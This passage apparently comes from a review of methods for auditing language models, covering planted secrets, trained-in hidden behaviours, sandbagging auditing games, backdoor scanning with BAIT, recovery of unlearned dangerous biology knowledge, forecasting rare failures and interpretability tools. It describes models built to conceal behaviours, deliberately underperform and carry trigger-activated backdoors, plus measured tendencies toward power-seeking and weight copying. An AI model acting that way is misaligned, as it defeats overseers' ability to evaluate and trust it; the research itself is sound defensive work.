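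The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange, plus any output from an extra method. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and had one guess at the word or gender and five at the instruction. The user asked ordinary questions in some exchanges, so the replies could contain clues, but demanded the secret in others, where a refusal would contain none.

The most successful methods needed only text. With prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. When the user demanded the secret, both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender. (A random guess at the gender would be right half the time.)

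Methods that read the model's activations also helped with these two secrets, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct demand without retrieving the secret internally, so there may be nothing to read. The same readings from the original models generally didn't help the auditor, so the readings that did help reflected the planted secret.

The paper's abstract describes prefilling as among the best methods in every setting, but all the methods did poorly when the prompt directly demanded the secret word. Asking for the word in another language worked better, because training had mainly suppressed the English word.

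Planted secrets can also be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained the word and gender models without adding unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box methods look far too good on the word models. For the later version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated material.

### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

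In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared more tools on more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and then trained them not to disclose these behaviours. The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

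| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | Text | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with many generated prompts | Text | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | Text | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | Text | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

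The three best tools used a second model to write varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools helped on some models. The researchers had planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them, and others by training on example conversations. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent conversation-trained models, they made almost no difference. Even a tool that produced good evidence didn't always help, because the investigator sometimes neglected it or drew the wrong conclusion.

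Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, which the investigator had to identify. The success rates therefore do not measure how often these tools would falsely indicate a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Deliberate underperformance

False alarms were central to an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do by performing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A password restored the hidden performance so the organisers could measure it, but a second team had to find the sandbaggers without the password.

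The second team had the models' weights. In the first phase, it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it could also train the models. To count as correct, the team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%.

| Model | What it did | Estimate, phase one | Estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
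| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one computer-security test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Of the five models, the team got one right in phase one and two in phase two. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the scoring rule may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but the individual mistakes are still informative.

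After phase one, the team said Cedar was the only model it would deploy. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a smaller model, and changing the prompt improved its results no more than it did for some honest models. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of its apparent size to do better and took its failures as evidence of sandbagging.

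The most useful method in phase one was a set of probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's activations. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, which Baobab and Oak used often, and the team didn't rely on them.

### Fine-tuning as a capability test

With training access, the team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on a single correct answer from a test, which sharply raised its score on the rest of the test. The team didn't have time to try this on Oak, but after the game Taylor and colleagues found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it sandbagged.

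A large improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something, however. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning brought out much more than the model had been withholding. Baobab, which was honest, still improved by 10 points on a science test. Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

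In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on more models. They studied unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model through further training. They examined 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in which one of eight unlearning methods had suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology. They tried to bring that knowledge back with five attacks that changed the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights.

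The table shows the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of these models answered correctly. Random guessing would score 0.25.

| Unlearning method | Before attacks | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
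| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who could only change the prompt would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. TAR best resisted attacks on the activations or weights, but it damaged the model so badly that the output was often not fluent.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied prompt attacks that most of the researchers had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. One step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

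Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it could have taught the models something new. But the fast recovery makes it more likely that most of the knowledge was still there. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, and others may behave differently.

One of the five prompt attacks, BEAST, uses token probabilities to choose what it adds to the prompt. The table gives the best result from all five, so BEAST scored at most 0.28 against representation rerouting, compared with 0.66 for the best attack on activations or weights. This is a direct sign that probabilities are a poor substitute for changing the model, but it comes from a single attack method.

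### Audits based on probabilities

None of the three audits with planted secrets lists output probabilities as a separate tool for the auditor. Taylor and colleagues say they didn't try methods based on a model's uncertainty or calibration. The view that grey-box access can't settle whether a model has a hidden capability is therefore largely inferred from what text-only methods missed and what fine-tuning found.

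An auditor with log-probabilities could check how a model ranked the answers it didn't choose. When a model without relevant knowledge gets a four-option question wrong, the correct option should be its second choice about a third of the time. A sandbagger that identifies the correct answer and avoids it might rank that answer second more often, or last more often. Log-probabilities for all four options would show this pattern much more directly than text. But if the sandbagger's probabilities also matched those of a weaker honest model, no test of the probabilities on those questions would detect the sandbagging.

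Two other kinds of experiment show that probabilities can reveal planted secrets in favourable conditions. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with the original. They run both on ordinary web text and record how much fine-tuning raised each token's logit at every position:

$$\Delta^v(x) = z^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - z^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Here *v* is a token and *x* is the text before it. At each position, the auditor keeps the tokens whose log-probability increased most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens turn up most often. Suppose fine-tuning on cake recipes raises the probability of "cake" after "The committee met on" from one in a million to one in 10,000. Both models would almost never write it there, but its log-probability has risen by 4.6. If the probability of "cake" keeps rising in unrelated sentences, the auditor has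 a clue about the training.

Log-probabilities would give the same ranking, since they differ from the logits only by a constant at each position.

On models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases without searching for any particular one. It also beat an earlier method that needs more access because it compares activations, including when the researchers diluted the fine-tuning data with ordinary text. However, some of the tokens reflected side effects of the training. For one model that had learned false facts about baking and computer code, a version of the method also picked out fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents.

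An outsider would struggle to use this method on a commercial model. It needs complete probability distributions from both the original model and the fine-tuned one. With a probability of one in 10,000, "cake" would almost never appear in a list of the top 20 tokens.

BAIT is a method for finding backdoors, which make a model give a particular response when the prompt contains a secret trigger. It can find the hidden response without knowing the trigger or having the original model. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts and examines the probabilities of what comes next. Suppose someone has trained a model to write "Buy Acme shoes today" whenever it sees a certain code. After "Buy", an ordinary model would continue differently for each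 prompt, but the backdoored model would tend to give "Acme" a high probability every time, then "shoes", then "today".

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, reports that BAIT won both of its rounds on language models. BAIT can miss a backdoor if the scan uses too few prompts, because the next token of the hidden response may then not rank first. With 20 prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the first step alone covers 2 million combinations.

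BAIT works because the hidden response is a fixed string of text. Neither the ability to answer biology questions nor a tendency to flatter users has such a string.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues offer the best evidence that output probabilities can warn of behaviour no test has yet produced. They start with the probability *p* that each test prompt produces a chosen behaviour, and turn it into a score that rises with *p*:

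$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

Here *ψ*(*n*) is the score that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and *a* and *b* are the fitted numbers. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions. Extending the line to a larger *n* gives the forecast.

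On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log *p* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and should fall by another third at 10,000 prompts, to 2.67, and again at 100,000, to 1.78. The forecast probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, even though an evaluator who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing.

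Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both, with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

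These tests depended on knowing what to look for. The researchers chose a harmful sentence in advance and measured the probability of either the whole sentence or one revealing keyword in it.

They also tried a broader measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any reply that contained the keyword. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. The forecasts were still good, with an average error of about 0.17 in the probability itself. This measure doesn't need log-probabilities, so the main benefit of having them here is that they greatly reduce the amount of sampling.

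In another experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They measured how likely the model was to choose answers that would increase its power, keep it running or copy its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the initial test had made a bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

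A model that hides a behavior behind a password could defeat this kind of forecast, because its probabilities on ordinary prompts might not reveal how it behaves when the password appears. An auditor also can't choose which output to score without knowing what the secret is. The method is therefore much better suited to estimating how often a known failure will occur than to discovering an unknown one.

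### Activation patching

Finding out what a model can do leaves open how it does it. In the earlier example, a prompt said only that a museum's café closed at 9 pm, and the model gave the same time for the museum. Deleting the sentence would show that the answer depended on it, but not what happened inside the network. Researchers can investigate that with activation patching, which has three steps:

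1. Run the prompt with "9 pm", save the activations, and record the difference between the logits of "9" and "8" as possible answers. Call this difference *D*₉.
2. Change the café's closing time in the prompt to 8 pm, run it, and record the same difference, *D*₈.
3. Run the 8 pm prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the 9 pm run. Let the network finish its calculation and record the new difference, *D*ₚ.

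The share of the original difference that the patch restores is:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_p - D_8}{D_9 - D_8}$$

Suppose *D*₉ is 4 and *D*₈ is −4. Patches in three places might give these made-up results:

| Activation replaced | *D*ₚ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, at the hour in the prompt | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| Late layer, at the hour in the prompt | −3.6 | 0.05 |
| Late layer, at the last token of the prompt | 3.2 | 0.90 |

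The information about the hour starts at the token that states the hour. By the late layer, the network has moved most of the information needed for the answer to the last token, where it produces that answer.

A grey-box user can do the measuring, since the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. But the user can't do the third step, which requires changing an activation partway through the model's calculation. Changing the prompt isn't a substitute, because it affects all later stages of the calculation at once.

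Patching can miss a cause when two parts of the network carry the same information. Replacing one may then have no effect, just as deleting one of two sentences with the same closing time had none. Patching can also put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce. The table shows where the network carries the hour, but not whether the model confused the café with the museum or copied the only time available. To find out which, the researcher would need pairs of prompts that differ in the place rather than the hour. Even then, the result might not hold for other prompts.

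### The logit lens

Researchers use the logit lens to look for words that a network represents partway through its calculation but suppresses before the end. The method multiplies the hidden state from a middle layer by the final matrix, as if the calculation had finished there.

In the four-token toy model, suppose the hidden state in a middle layer after "The cat sat on the" is (−1, 3). The final matrix turns it into logits of 2 for "mat", −1 for "chair", 3 for "train" and 0 for "pear", which gives "train" a probability of about 70%. Later layers then change the hidden state to (3, 1), and the probability of "train" falls to 3.5%. A user who sees only the output can't tell that "train" was ever the leading candidate, because many different middle states could lead to the same final one.

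With enough log-probabilities, an outsider can recover the final hidden state up to an unknown matrix, but not the earlier hidden states. The logit lens therefore needs white-box access or an API that returns those earlier states.

Even with that access, the results can be hard to interpret. On ordinary questions, the logit lens helped Cywiński and colleagues' auditor find secrets, but a related method sometimes produced words for both genders when the secret was the user's gender. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the logit lens helped little on any type of model. A word that appears in a middle layer might be a suppressed answer or something the network used for another purpose.

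Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to label, have a similar problem. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found features for programming errors and hedging that were active in both sandbaggers. But when they ran the original Llama 3.3 70B on the same tests, its most active feature had a label about refusing unethical requests. The model hadn't refused anything, and an auditor who didn't know its history could easily have taken that label for a sign of sandbagging.
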